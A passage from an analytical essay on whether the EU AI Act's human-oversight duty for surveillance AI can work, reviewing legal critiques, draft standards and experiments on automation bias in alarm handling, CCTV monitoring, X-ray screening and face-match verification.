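The GDPR also requires an impact assessment before large-scale, systematic monitoring of public areas, and some countries have their own rules, such as France's on video analytics at large events. All these rules mainly protect people whom a system wrongly affects. They do little about guards who ignore correct alerts, because closing an alert is not normally a decision against anyone.

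### Can the duty be met, and can anyone enforce it?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, challenged the whole approach in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green compared 41 policies requiring human oversight with research on how people work with algorithms, and concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them. Green also argued that when people wrongly believe a human check works, it makes a faulty system look acceptable and shifts blame to the person doing the checking. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned oversight works, and that the public should be able to review that case before the agency adopts the system.

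In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier focused on clause (b). In their view, the Act puts the duty mainly on providers, although over-reliance also arises from working conditions set by deployers, such as time pressure and workload. They also doubt that a regulator can enforce a duty of awareness. After a wrongful stop, the provider can point to its manual and the deployer to its training records. The regulator would have to show that the operator was not enabled to be aware of a bias that people often do not notice in themselves. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly, and suggest that technical standards refer to current research on it.

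The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, took a related position in a 2025 paper, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. It called some common assumptions about how people monitor such systems overly optimistic and listed practical measures for providers and deployers. The European Commission accepts part of the criticism. In its draft, it explains that lie-detection tools at borders are high-risk because their output may significantly influence a human's final decision through over-reliance and automation bias.

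One reply to the critics is that oversight need not mean that a person approves every output. In an earlier paper, *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Laux distinguished human involvement that forms part of a decision from involvement that corrects decisions afterwards. Article 14 allows both. For example, a supervisor might sample closed alerts every week, see that night-time precision has collapsed and switch the system off, which would be oversight under clauses (a), (d) and (e). Evidence that people are poor at spotting single errors under time pressure does little to show whether they can spot a pattern in a month of records.

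This reply works well for fence analytics, where a manager can compare a sample of alerts with what really happened. It doesn't work for the two-person check on remote biometric identification, because Article 14(5) requires people to verify each identification before anyone acts on it, so the law depends on people judging single cases well. Later correction also comes too late for someone whom police have already stopped or arrested.

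Enforcement will probably depend on whether regulators demand results or paperwork. Article 14(1) gives them a basis for demanding results because it requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". A regulator could ask a provider to plant errors in a test and show how many the test operators catch. The clauses that follow do not expressly require such a test, however, and because the duty is general, providers will probably look for a standard that spells out what is enough.

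### The unfinished standard on human oversight

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing that standard, currently a draft numbered prEN 18229-3. Once the EU's Official Journal publishes a harmonised standard's reference, regulators presume that a system that conforms to the standard meets the corresponding requirements. Providers of remote biometric identification systems have an additional incentive to apply harmonised standards, because Article 43 allows them to assess their own systems if they apply the standards fully and otherwise requires an outside body to assess them.

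The harmonised standards are late. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The first standard, on quality management, appeared that month, and the others were still in development. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued practical recommendations in its *Human oversight guideline* (2025), which it plans to revise as standards develop.

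Human oversight was at first one topic in a broader document. The Spanish guideline, revised in December 2025, refers to a draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. By March 2026, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute, listed a separate part on transparency and human oversight. The version in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which the German standards institute published on 7 August 2026, covers human oversight alone. Public comment closed on 7 October.

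DIN's published table of contents suggests that the draft goes further than Article 14 on several points. It has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it, which the Act leaves out. Other clauses cover the time available to react, overload, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically impossible. The draft groups oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by alerts, and continuous monitoring, so oversight is evidently not limited to approving each case. For remote biometric identification, it has clauses on technically preventing the release of unreviewed identifications and on reviewers' competence and independence from one another.

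The document's scope may limit its effect in control rooms. *AI trustworthiness framework*, its entry at the British standards body BSI, describes it as intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A clause can require a provider to plan for overloaded operators, but the deployer decides how many people work each shift.

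## Laboratory experiments on alarms, video and X-ray alerts

Article 14 requires effective oversight but sets no measure of it. Experimenters can measure it directly because they decide beforehand which alerts are true, then count the false alerts a participant stops and the true ones a participant dismisses. Few control rooms can do this. Most of this research comes from aviation, process control and airport screening, and many of the participants were students, so the results need some interpretation before they can be applied to a guard watching a bank of cameras.

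### Ignoring alarms

Psychologists call the habit of ignoring alarms after many false ones the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, aimed to confirm and measure this effect. Their 138 undergraduates worked on a demanding hand-eye task while aircraft cockpit alarms went off, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms at roughly the rate at which they expected them to be true, a pattern called probability matching. The remaining 10% or so went to an extreme, ignoring the alarms that were 25% reliable and following those that were 75% reliable, according to Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a dissertation on how people use unreliable alarms.

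Probability matching reduces accuracy. Suppose three-quarters of the alarms are true and the student has no other information. Answering every alarm is right 75% of the time, while answering a random three-quarters of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). When only a quarter of the alarms are true, it is better to ignore them all, provided that missing a true alarm is no worse than responding to a false one.

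In security, missing a real alarm usually does much more harm than checking a false one. Checking an alert is worthwhile when alert precision exceeds the cost of checking divided by the cost of ignoring a real alert. At the warehouse's 2% precision, checking every alert is worthwhile if a missed intrusion costs more than fifty times as much as a three-minute review. An operator who matched their response rate to that precision would open two alerts in a hundred and find about one in fifty of the intrusions that the software had flagged. Bliss and colleagues did not test alarms below 25% reliability, so this calculation is not a forecast, but it illustrates how little oversight matching could leave.

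People respond to alarms differently when they can check the underlying data. Schuler describes a 2003 analysis by Bliss of seven earlier studies, in which participants who could not verify alarms were much more likely to respond to every one. In 2014, Manzey and colleagues reported four experiments in a simulated chemical plant, where the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90%. Without further information, most participants either followed or ignored at least 90% of the alarms, and they ignored that many only when half of the alarms or fewer were true. These extremes became less common when participants could consult the underlying data, except where the smallest share of alarms were true. Schuler points out that totals for a whole session can hide a change in behavior, since someone who obeyed every alarm for the first tenth of the session and ignored the rest would count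 as mixed.

Unlike a guard who hears only "alarm, zone four" over the radio, a camera operator with a clip and a live view is in the same position as the participants who could check, as long as there is time to look.

Air traffic controllers do not seem to behave like Bliss's students. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed the radar tracks around 495 real-world alerts that two aircraft were getting too close, 45% of which were false. Control centres with more false alerts had more alerts that drew no response, but the researchers found no sign that controllers were ignoring true alerts or responding to them later. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. A conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, covered 497 alerts at five facilities,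 47% of them false, and also found no link between a facility's false-alert rate and how often aircraft came too close together.

The most likely explanation is that the controllers were already watching the same aircraft, so they seldom learned anything new from an alert and could easily recognise a false one. Bliss's students had little information besides the alarm. An operator responsible for forty camera streams knows what is happening on perhaps two or three of them, and is closer to the students' situation on the rest.

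Half the alerts in the controllers' system were also true, a far better rate than most fence cameras achieve. But Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in the high-altitude part of the US system were a nuisance. In a West African system, experts classed 313 of 315 conflict alerts over eleven months as false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024). We cannot infer from the reassuring 2009 result how controllers behave there.

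### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

Operators can use an alert system by acting when it raises an alarm, which researchers call compliance, and by relaxing when it does not, which they call reliance. Compliance should depend on alert precision, while reliance should depend on the negative predictive value, the share of silences that are correct. The same person can show more of one and less of the other. When a coming conflict was hard to picture, the controllers whom Wickens and colleagues studied relied more on the alert system but complied less with its alerts.

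Schuler pooled 22 studies in which people used an imperfect alarm while doing another task, and separated following the system blindly from checking it against other information. On average, participants blindly obeyed 44% of alarms and blindly trusted 60% of silences. For every ten-point rise in precision, they blindly obeyed about seven percentage points more of the alarms and checked about five points fewer. Blind obedience became more common than checking once precision passed about 70%. For silences, the threshold was around 60%. Both thresholds are rough, because the figures on checking come from only three articles for alarms and two for silences.

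If these findings hold even approximately, people limit their checking in a reasonable way, but they check accurate systems less carefully. A number-plate reader that is right nine times in ten is accurate enough that most people would stop checking its alerts, and they would then miss the one in ten that is wrong.

Missed events may damage trust more than false alarms, but the evidence is inconclusive. Schuler cites a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which precision had to drop from 90% to 70% before blind obedience to alarms fell by about a quarter. Blind trust in silence fell by a similar amount when the reliability of silence dropped only from 98% to 93%. In Schuler's own pooled data, however, the difference between the two slopes could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37).

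Experiments expose participants to far more missed events than a security system does. In Manzey's simulated plant, when no alarm sounded, nothing was wrong between 41% and 98% of the time, so participants could learn within an hour that relying on silence was unsafe. The warehouse guard would have one miss every ten days to learn from, and would hear of it only if someone later found the damage.

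### How reliable an aid has to be

People in this field often quote 70% as the reliability below which an aid does more harm than good. The figure comes from a 2007 synthesis by Wickens and Dixon. According to *Separation Management*, a 2012 technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, the synthesis covered 16 studies and 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison from −2 to 2, based on whether the aid made a statistically significant difference and in which direction, and fitted a straight line to the scores. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77.

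Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis using Cohen's d, which measures the size of a difference (0.2 is small and 0.8 is large). They dropped some studies that lacked a proper comparison without the aid and added three others, which left 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Their line crossed zero at 0.65, close to the earlier figure, but the confidence interval ran from 0.39 to 0.72. Only two of the 12 studies showed any harm from the aid, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without those two studies, the line would not cross zero.

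The definition of reliability is a greater difficulty for security. In this research it means the share of all events that the system classifies correctly:

reliability = (real events flagged + harmless events left alone) / all events

Nearly all the events a camera records are harmless, so the second term is much larger than the first. The warehouse system with the 1% false-alarm rate is 99% reliable by this formula, although 98 of every 100 alerts are wrong. Software that never sent an alert would score 99.98%. A supplier of a useless product could therefore truthfully claim to be far above the 70% threshold. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with the aircraft-conflict software they assessed, which passed their 65% threshold when they counted every harmless pair of aircraft and failed when they counted none.

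A threshold for alert precision would be more useful, but the researchers could not find one. Precision had no statistically reliable relationship with how much the aid helped (p = 0.34).

| Task and participants | Reliability | Alert precision | Effect of the aid (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial visual search, students | 75% | 23% | +1.02 and +1.84 |
| Artificial detection task, students | 95% | 40% | +0.43 and +0.50 |
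| Baggage screening, volunteers who were not screeners | 78% | 47% | +0.61 to +2.46 |
| Simulated flight, students | 60% | 56% | −2.23 and −2.37 |
| Operating an unmanned aircraft, pilots and students | 64% | 67% | −0.42 and −0.78 |
| Air traffic control, certified controllers | 75% | 75% | +0.49 |

Aids with 23% and 47% precision helped, while others with 56% and 67% did harm. In both harmful cases, the alarm covered a side task that people had to fit around something more important. In the first three rows, people had only the aided task. This suggests that a poor detector may still help someone whose whole job is to review its alerts, but may hinder a receptionist who also watches the cameras. The evidence for the harm is thin, for the reason Rein and colleagues give.

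### Accepting wrong advice

The FAA pool also includes a flight-simulator experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. The aid handled 88 of 100 events correctly, comfortably above either threshold, and Rein and colleagues entered its effect as zero, an estimate based on incomplete reporting. But students with the aid were much more likely than those without it to miss the events it failed to announce, so an average over all events is the wrong test for human oversight.

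In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey explained this kind of over-trust mainly by attention. People with several things to do shift their attention away from tasks the machine appears to be handling. They found the effect in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that it can't be cured by simple practice or prevented by instructions. This is a problem for the AI Act's clause on automation bias, which relies on overseers being aware of the bias.

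*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, looks at the first failure after a long run of correct performance, and distinguishes a system that gives wrong advice from one that gives none. For a security operator, wrong advice would be an alert that names the wrong person or the wrong fence, and missing advice would be a camera system that raises no alert during a break-in. A session in which the system fails every few minutes doesn't measure how people respond to that first failure, because by the third failure the participant is on guard.

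Medical imaging offers a direct measure of errors caused by AI. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a paper on liability law, reports a randomised experiment by Wang and colleagues (2023) in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans with and without AI. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Bauer sees this as a failure of the AI Act's clause on automation bias, of a kind its drafters anticipated but cannot prevent.

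The figure is a share of errors, so it does not measure how often clinicians followed wrong advice or whether they made more mistakes overall. If an aid cut a group's errors from 40 to 22 and caused 10 of the 22, about 45% of the remaining errors would be due to automation bias, but the patients would still be better off. The experiment does show that trained people can accept a wrong suggestion even while looking at the original image. An operator who has both the alert and the footage is in the same situation.

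People also make too little use of good aids. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants judged whether a signal was present, with or without an aid that gave a verdict and an estimate of its certainty. The aid would be right about 93% of the time at a neutral threshold, but people using it did little better than if they had combined their judgement with the aid's in one of the least efficient ways. Pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently.

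People may rely on a machine when they are not looking at the evidence themselves, as when they are busy flying a simulator, but trust their own judgment over the machine's output when they are examining the signal directly. That would explain both sets of results. If so, the same operator may wrongly overrule a correct alert while studying the clip, and miss an unflagged intruder on a camera nobody is watching. This interpretation combines results from different tasks, and I know of no experiment with security staff that tests it directly.

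### Watching video

Measuring what AI adds to camera surveillance requires knowing how well people perform without it. Donald and colleagues, whose comparison of novices and specialists appears above, first tested 42 full-time camera operators. The operators watched a 90-minute video and tried to spot four types of target behaviour without software prompts. As a group, they showed no decline in performance over the 90 minutes.

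The declines among novices and generalists appeared in a second stage, after the researchers added 31 novices and divided the 42 operators by job. The groups were small and not randomly assigned, so the specialists may have been better at watching to begin with. A companion paper on the 73 participants, *Task disengagement and implications for vigilance performance in CCTV surveillance*, describes people drifting in and out of engagement with the task in different ways, and a smooth average curve can hide much of that variation.

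For human oversight, the detection rate matters more than the decline. The participants missed half of the target behaviours and also raised many false alarms. Video analytics that miss one event in five would look poor on a data sheet but would still outperform this group on these targets.

Trained operators seem to judge ambiguous scenes better than other people. The University of Bristol's *'Waiting strategy' helps street camera operators to judge suspicious events* summarises an experiment by Christina Howard and colleagues (2013), who showed participants 80 one-minute clips of places such as a car park, a nightclub entrance and a cashpoint. Participants moved a joystick to show how suspicious each scene seemed while a device tracked their eyes. Operators from Manchester City Council's control room looked at the relevant part of the picture earlier than untrained observers, but took slightly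 longer to call a scene suspicious, apparently waiting about two seconds. The operators also agreed with one another more on ambiguous footage.

Howard's team suggests that the two-second wait may be a deliberate way to gather more information and avoid false alarms. No software sent alerts in this experiment. An alert that arrives already labelled, with a timer running, would leave less time for that wait, though the team did not test this.

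Dadashi, Stedmon and Pridmore (2013), in *Semi-automated CCTV surveillance*, came closer to an AI-assisted control room. They built a simulated system that helped operators detect and track people on camera and displayed different levels of information about its confidence. When that information was reliable, operators reported less workload and had more capacity left for a second task. The main results concern workload. Spare capacity is useful only if operators use it for checking, and research on attention suggests that some will not.

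*Hybrid Security Systems* (2024) tested trained and untrained people on surveillance tasks with and without AI help. With AI, untrained people responded faster and detected more events, but they also made more mistakes. Trained people responded faster, missed fewer events and made no more mistakes than they did without AI. A company that uses AI to replace experienced guards with cheaper novices might therefore respond faster but let more wrong alerts through.

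### The twenty-minute claim

Sellers of video analytics often say that human attention collapses after about 20 minutes at a screen. In a typical example, the vendor Ambient.ai says on its page *The Human Ceiling* that detection falls below acceptable levels after about 20 minutes, citing Norman Mackworth's 1948 research and a 1999 US National Institute of Justice publication.

Neither Mackworth's experiments nor Green's 1999 guide is good support for the 20-minute figure. The British military commissioned Mackworth in 1943 to find out why radar operators in aircraft were missing German submarines, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. In his experiments, Royal Air Force observers watched a clock hand for two hours and had to notice when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance began to decline after half an hour, not 20 minutes, and according to Taylor-Phillips,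 Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Mackworth recommended half-hour shifts. Green's *The Appropriate and Effective Use of Security Technologies in U.S. Schools* is a planning guide for schools and police, so at best it repeats someone else's measurement.

Donald reports in *Optimal characteristics of inserted graphic objects in stimulating CCTV operator vigilance*, the thesis behind the camera study, that most vigilance research over 60 years found a decline starting after 20 to 35 minutes. The popular figure of 20 minutes is therefore the early end of a range, and the studies describe a decline well short of a collapse. Another popular figure, 15 minutes, rests on anecdotes that nobody has linked to detection.

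Outside the laboratory, even the decline in performance over time is hard to find. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 608 indexed studies of the subject but only four of people doing their real work. In a wartime study, radar operators got worse after 30 minutes when looking for submarines and after 45 when looking for aircraft. A later study found no decline among 16 radar operators. Airport baggage screeners who worked for up to 60 minutes detected as many planted threats as colleagues who stopped after 20. Norwegian radiologists found slightly fewer cancers as a session went on, but this may have had other causes, such as radiologists leaving harder cases until later.

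Taylor-Phillips and colleagues studied 360 experts who read breast scans from more than a million women in England. Their cancer detection rate did not change over 200 consecutive cases, which took most of them over two hours. They became faster and called back fewer women for further tests, falling from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% by the 200th case. The readers seemed to grow more reluctant to call a doubtful scan suspicious, without becoming any worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue.

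These experts set their own pace and took breaks when they liked, which matters when comparing them with guards. Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, distinguish searching a picture, which the searcher controls, from watching a scene that keeps changing regardless. Watching live cameras is the second kind of work, while reviewing a queue of flagged clips is much closer to the first. An AI system that turns watching into reviewing may therefore reduce the problem Mackworth studied, but it also removes the person who might have noticed what the software did not flag.

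### X-ray screening

Airport screening is the laboratory task closest to AI-assisted security, since the participants are often professionals and the software marks possible threats for them. In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) had 122 airport screeners do a simulated X-ray task with an explosives detection system. They varied the system's accuracy, its sensitivity (how well it tells explosives from harmless items) and its alert precision.

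The alert system added little when screeners were confident and did well without help, but a more sensitive system helped a great deal when they did badly. Whether they acted on its alarms depended on its precision, the share of alarms that were correct. With a false-alarm rate of 20% and a precision of 30%, screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on difficult targets.

These results show a problem with asking a person to confirm what software has found. The software is most useful on targets the screener cannot recognise, but on those targets the screener cannot independently tell a true alarm from a false one and can rely only on experience of how often the system is right. Hügli and colleagues recommend clear instructions on how to respond whenever precision falls below 50%, as it would for most fence analytics.

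Precision of 30% is also higher than a real checkpoint could expect for explosives. A system that catches 80% to 90% of targets and has a 20% false-alarm rate reaches 30% precision only if roughly one bag in ten contains a target. Real bombs are extremely rare in cabin baggage, so nearly every explosives alarm at a working checkpoint is false, except those triggered by planted test images.

An alarm can also correctly flag a bag but mark the wrong spot in it. In a later experiment with this kind of system, some alarms marked a harmless spot in an image that had a gun or knife elsewhere. Screeners missed more knives in those images than when the system made no such mistake. A likely reason is that whether people notice something unexpected depends heavily on what they are prepared to see, according to work reviewed in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?* An alert labelled "person at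 gate" might similarly draw an operator's attention away from a second person at the fence.

In two further experiments, screeners at two international airports searched for explosives with and without the software. Experienced screeners already found improvised bombs well, and the software improved only their detection of bare explosives. Screeners with about a year's service improved substantially on both. Length of service may not fully explain the difference, because staff at the two airports also differed in how familiar they were with such aids.

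### What a laboratory session leaves out

Experiments need enough targets to measure errors, so their targets appear far more often than real intrusions do. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a model of search in which people looking for very rare targets are just as able to recognise them, but stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they report one. Even among the breast scans, 0.8% of the women had a cancer that screening detected, about forty times the share of real intrusions at the warehouse. Laboratory results therefore probably overstate how readily people act on alerts in a place where nothing has happened for months.

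Participants also learn faster than operators can. In Schuler's experiments, people got feedback after every trial. They adjusted to the system's errors and gave up some accuracy in detecting threats to do better at a second task. An operator who closes an alert without opening it gets no such feedback and may believe for years that it was false.

The experiments with the longest exposures in this literature involve very few people. Schuler mentions a 1988 experiment by Sorkin and colleagues in which six students each completed roughly 8,000 trials. The warehouse guard, at 102 alerts a day, would see that many alerts in about eleven weeks. We cannot learn from the short experiments whether habits formed in one afternoon strengthen or fade over such a period.

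Mistakes in laboratory experiments, such as missing a simulated intruder or stopping the wrong simulated passenger, do not lead to injuries or lawsuits. Participants also know they are being watched, which may make them more careful than they would be on a night shift. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite evidence from medical imaging that performance in experiments does not reflect performance in practice. Laboratory results could overstate or understate the effect, so a figure such as the share of unannounced events that Skitka's students missed is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size in a control room.

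Most of these experiments test one person using one system. An operator at work can ask a colleague for a second look or radio a guard who can see the fence. Such help could catch many errors that a lone participant would miss, but it could also give false reassurance, since Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in teams too. A supervisor who glances at a flagged clip has seen the same alert as the operator and may defer to it for the same reason.

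## Experiments on checking face matches, alone and in pairs

The AI Act requires a second check by a colleague when an alert is a face match, with an exemption for some police and border work. How much the colleague adds depends first on how well one person does the job alone. The operator compares two pictures, usually a camera frame and a stored photograph, and decides whether they show the same person. In most cases the operator has never met anyone in either picture.

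### Why strangers' faces are hard to compare

People easily recognise a friend in a bad photograph because they have seen that face in different lighting and with different expressions. With a stranger, they can't tell whether a difference between two pictures means two people or one person on different days. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, put the usual error rate for matching strangers' faces at 10% to 20% for good pictures taken in favourable conditions. They report that rates above 30% are common with pictures as varied as those in real use.

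Checking faces for a living does not reliably make people better at it. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, asked officers who issue passports to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else, and on a standard test they did no better than the general public. Individual scores ranged from 57% to 95%, and neither training nor length of service explained who did well.

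An operator who checks a face recognition system's matches has an even harder job, because the software picks the people who look most alike out of thousands of strangers. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, used four commercial algorithms to compare photographs of about 2,000 people, and picked out pairs of different people whom an algorithm would have declared the same. Some of these false matches appeared only at loose thresholds, which wrongly match between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of different people. Others remained at strict thresholds, which wrongly match between one in 100,000 and one in a million. Then 801 untrained volunteers each judged twelve pairs, nine false matches and three true ones, without knowing what the algorithm had decided.

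The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches from the loose settings and 21% of those from the strict ones. They recognised only 67% of the true matches, if "not sure" counts as a rejection. The task was easier because the photographs were better than most security cameras produce, but harder because the researchers chose the most similar pairs in each band. Since most of the pairs showed different people, volunteers may also have become more inclined to answer "different".

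A stricter threshold therefore weakens the human check, as Edakoth and colleagues warn for police work, but it lets fewer false matches through overall. Moving from one false match in 1,000 comparisons to one in 100,000 removes 99 of every 100 false matches. Reviewers accept about two and a half times as large a share of those that remain, so the number that gets past both the software and the reviewer falls roughly fortyfold. The human check adds less at the strict setting because the software has already removed the easy cases.

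The choice of software matters too. At the strict settings, the share of false matches that volunteers accepted varied nearly twofold between the four algorithms, which were about equally accurate. A police force that compares only accuracy figures would not learn which product's mistakes are easier for its staff to spot.

### Choosing from a list of candidates

When investigators search a database for an unknown face, the software usually returns a list of the closest candidates. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on such lists, with the kind of software the Australian Passport Office uses to look for people who apply under a second name. For each applicant, the software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight closest faces. On half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked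 face with an earlier photograph of the applicant, which for adults was almost ten years old on average. Participants had to find the applicant or say that the applicant was not on the list.

In the first experiment, 36 students gave the right answer for 45% of adult applicants, 41% of adolescents and 39% of children. The second experiment allowed 18 seconds per list. Untrained students and members of the public were right 47.6% of the time. Passport review staff, who had worked in the office for eight years on average and checked about 60 such lists a day, were right 48.1% of the time. Seven facial examiners, specialists who investigate suspected fraud, were right 69.1% of the time.

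Answering "not there" to every list would have scored 50% and caught no fraud, so the review staff's score is very poor. Among the passport staff, individual scores ran from 20% to 85% and were again unrelated to years in the job. The examiners did better because they chose the wrong face less often. When the applicant was on the list, they answered "not there" as often as everyone else.

A sample of seven examiners is too small to show why they did better. White and colleagues point out that the best people may have stayed in the role, or that working together and getting feedback may have improved their skills. The test probably overstates everyone's performance in one respect, because targets are much more common in it than at work. Half of its lists contained the applicant, whereas White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent.

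The researchers also shuffled the faces, so participants did not know which one the software had ranked first. Many real systems show the ranking, which can influence the reviewer. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which researchers randomised the order of fingerprint search results before showing them to examiners. According to the paper, the examiners spent more time on the print that seemed to be the software's top choice.

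### When the software's verdict comes first

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, modelled the work of staff who supervise electronic passport gates. In each experiment, 30 students judged 210 pairs of faces, all but 15 of them true matches. A label beside each pair read "same", "different" or "unresolved", as if a computer had already compared the faces. In the first two experiments, the label was right for 60% of the pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the rest. The researchers told the first group to ignore the labels and the second group to check each pair carefully, since some labels would be wrong.

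In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) ran a similar test on a broader group of 343 adults in Maryland, with twelve difficult pairs and labels that were right half the time. One group saw no labels, a second saw labels said to come from a computer, and a third saw labels said to come from another person. The table gives the share of wrong answers in both studies.

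| Experiment | Error | Correct label | No verdict | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fysh and Bindemann, "ignore the labels" | Accepting two different people | 31% | 37% | 39% |
| | Rejecting a true match | 19% | 24% | 28% |
| Fysh and Bindemann, "check the pairs" | Accepting two different people | 30% | 31% | 52% |
| | Rejecting a true match | 15% | 26% | 34% |
| Howard and colleagues | Accepting two different people | 17% | 19% | 25% |
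| | Rejecting a true match | 28% | 30% | 34% |

A false face-match alert corresponds to a wrong "same" label on two different people. When students set out to check the labels, as an overseer should, they accepted the wrong label for 52% of these pairs. That figure is imprecise because it comes from only 90 judgements, three per student. Howard and colleagues measured a smaller effect, but people in their study moved towards the labels even though the labels carried no information.

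In their third experiment, Fysh and Bindemann showed no wrong labels for the first two-thirds of the session, and told students whether each answer was correct during the first third. Once wrong labels appeared, accuracy on pairs showing different people was 39 percentage points lower under a wrong label than under a correct one, compared with 22 points in the second experiment. Each student saw only one wrongly labelled pair of this kind, so the size of the gap is unreliable, though its direction fits the research on first failures.

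Howard and colleagues distinguished two ways a label could impair face matching. It might distract people from the faces, making them worse at telling similar strangers from true matches, or it might change how much resemblance they require before they answer "same". They found only the second effect. Volunteers told matching from non-matching pairs about as well with labels as without, but they required less resemblance when the label said "same" and more when it said "different".

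They also found that a verdict attributed to a person swayed volunteers as much as one attributed to a computer, although the volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify a face more than a computer's (18% against 8%). A second checker who can see the first checker's verdict is in much the same position as these volunteers.

Carragher and Hancock objected that both studies used invented verdicts from an implausibly bad system, and that people rely less on an aid they know to be poor. In five experiments, they based the verdicts on the output of a real algorithm. People who saw verdicts from a system that was right more than 90% of the time did better than they had alone, but on average they never did as well as the system by itself. They overruled many correct verdicts and accepted many wrong ones. Even when the researchers made the system err only on pairs that at least 89% of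 people judge correctly unaided, participants often failed to correct it.

Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, report that the accuracy of 101 participants from two of those experiments rose from 76% alone to 85% with a system that was 97.6% accurate. In a new experiment with 160 people, accuracy rose from 82% to 91% with a system that was 95% accurate. The researchers had told participants how accurate the system was, but most still correctly predicted that they would score below it. Three people who had made no mistakes alone made one, two and three mistakes with the system's help, though on different faces.

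Overall accuracy is a poor measure of oversight here too, because an operator who stops one false match but also rejects three true ones may still be worth having if the false match could lead to a wrongful arrest. Software also makes some mistakes that a person should catch at a glance. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026), for example, mentions algorithms that match people of different sexes. It also concludes that people are currently the weaker member of the team, since the algorithm outperforms most of them even when they have its help.

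One possible remedy is to have people give their own answer before they see the system's verdict. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, had 129 participants do this. Each pair of faces disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave a first answer, saw the verdict of a system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer. The verdict improved accuracy most when the faces had been visible for only two seconds. Final accuracy again stayed below the system's own. When the system was wrong, participants abandoned some correct first answers, and their final answers were less accurate than their first at every viewing time. They may have yielded more readily because they could not look at the faces again.

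An algorithm's decision probably influences people more when the picture is poor. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that the decision shifted people's ratings further when the faces were masked. A distant, half-turned face on a street camera may have a similar effect, but the researchers tested only masks.

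### The arithmetic of a second checker

The argument for adding a second checker is that two people who err independently will rarely make the same mistake. If each wrongly confirms a false match 20% of the time, which is close to the rate among Edakoth's volunteers at the strict settings, both will confirm it 20% × 20% = 4% of the time, so the second checker removes four-fifths of the errors.

If the errors are related, the gain shrinks. For two checkers who each confirm a match with probability p, and whose answers have correlation r, the formula is:

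chance that both confirm = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The correlation is 0 when one checker's answer doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 when the two always answer alike. At 0.5, both confirm the false match 12% of the time (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12). At 1, both confirm it 20% of the time, so the second checker adds nothing.

The formula also shows that more true matches are missed when both checkers must agree before anyone acts. If each checker confirms a true match 90% of the time, two checkers deciding independently will both confirm only 81% of true matches.

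| Checking arrangement | False matches confirmed | True matches confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 20% | 90% |
| Two checkers, correlation 0 | 4% | 81% |
| Two checkers, correlation 0.5 | 12% | 85.5% |
| Two checkers, correlation 1 | 20% | 90% |

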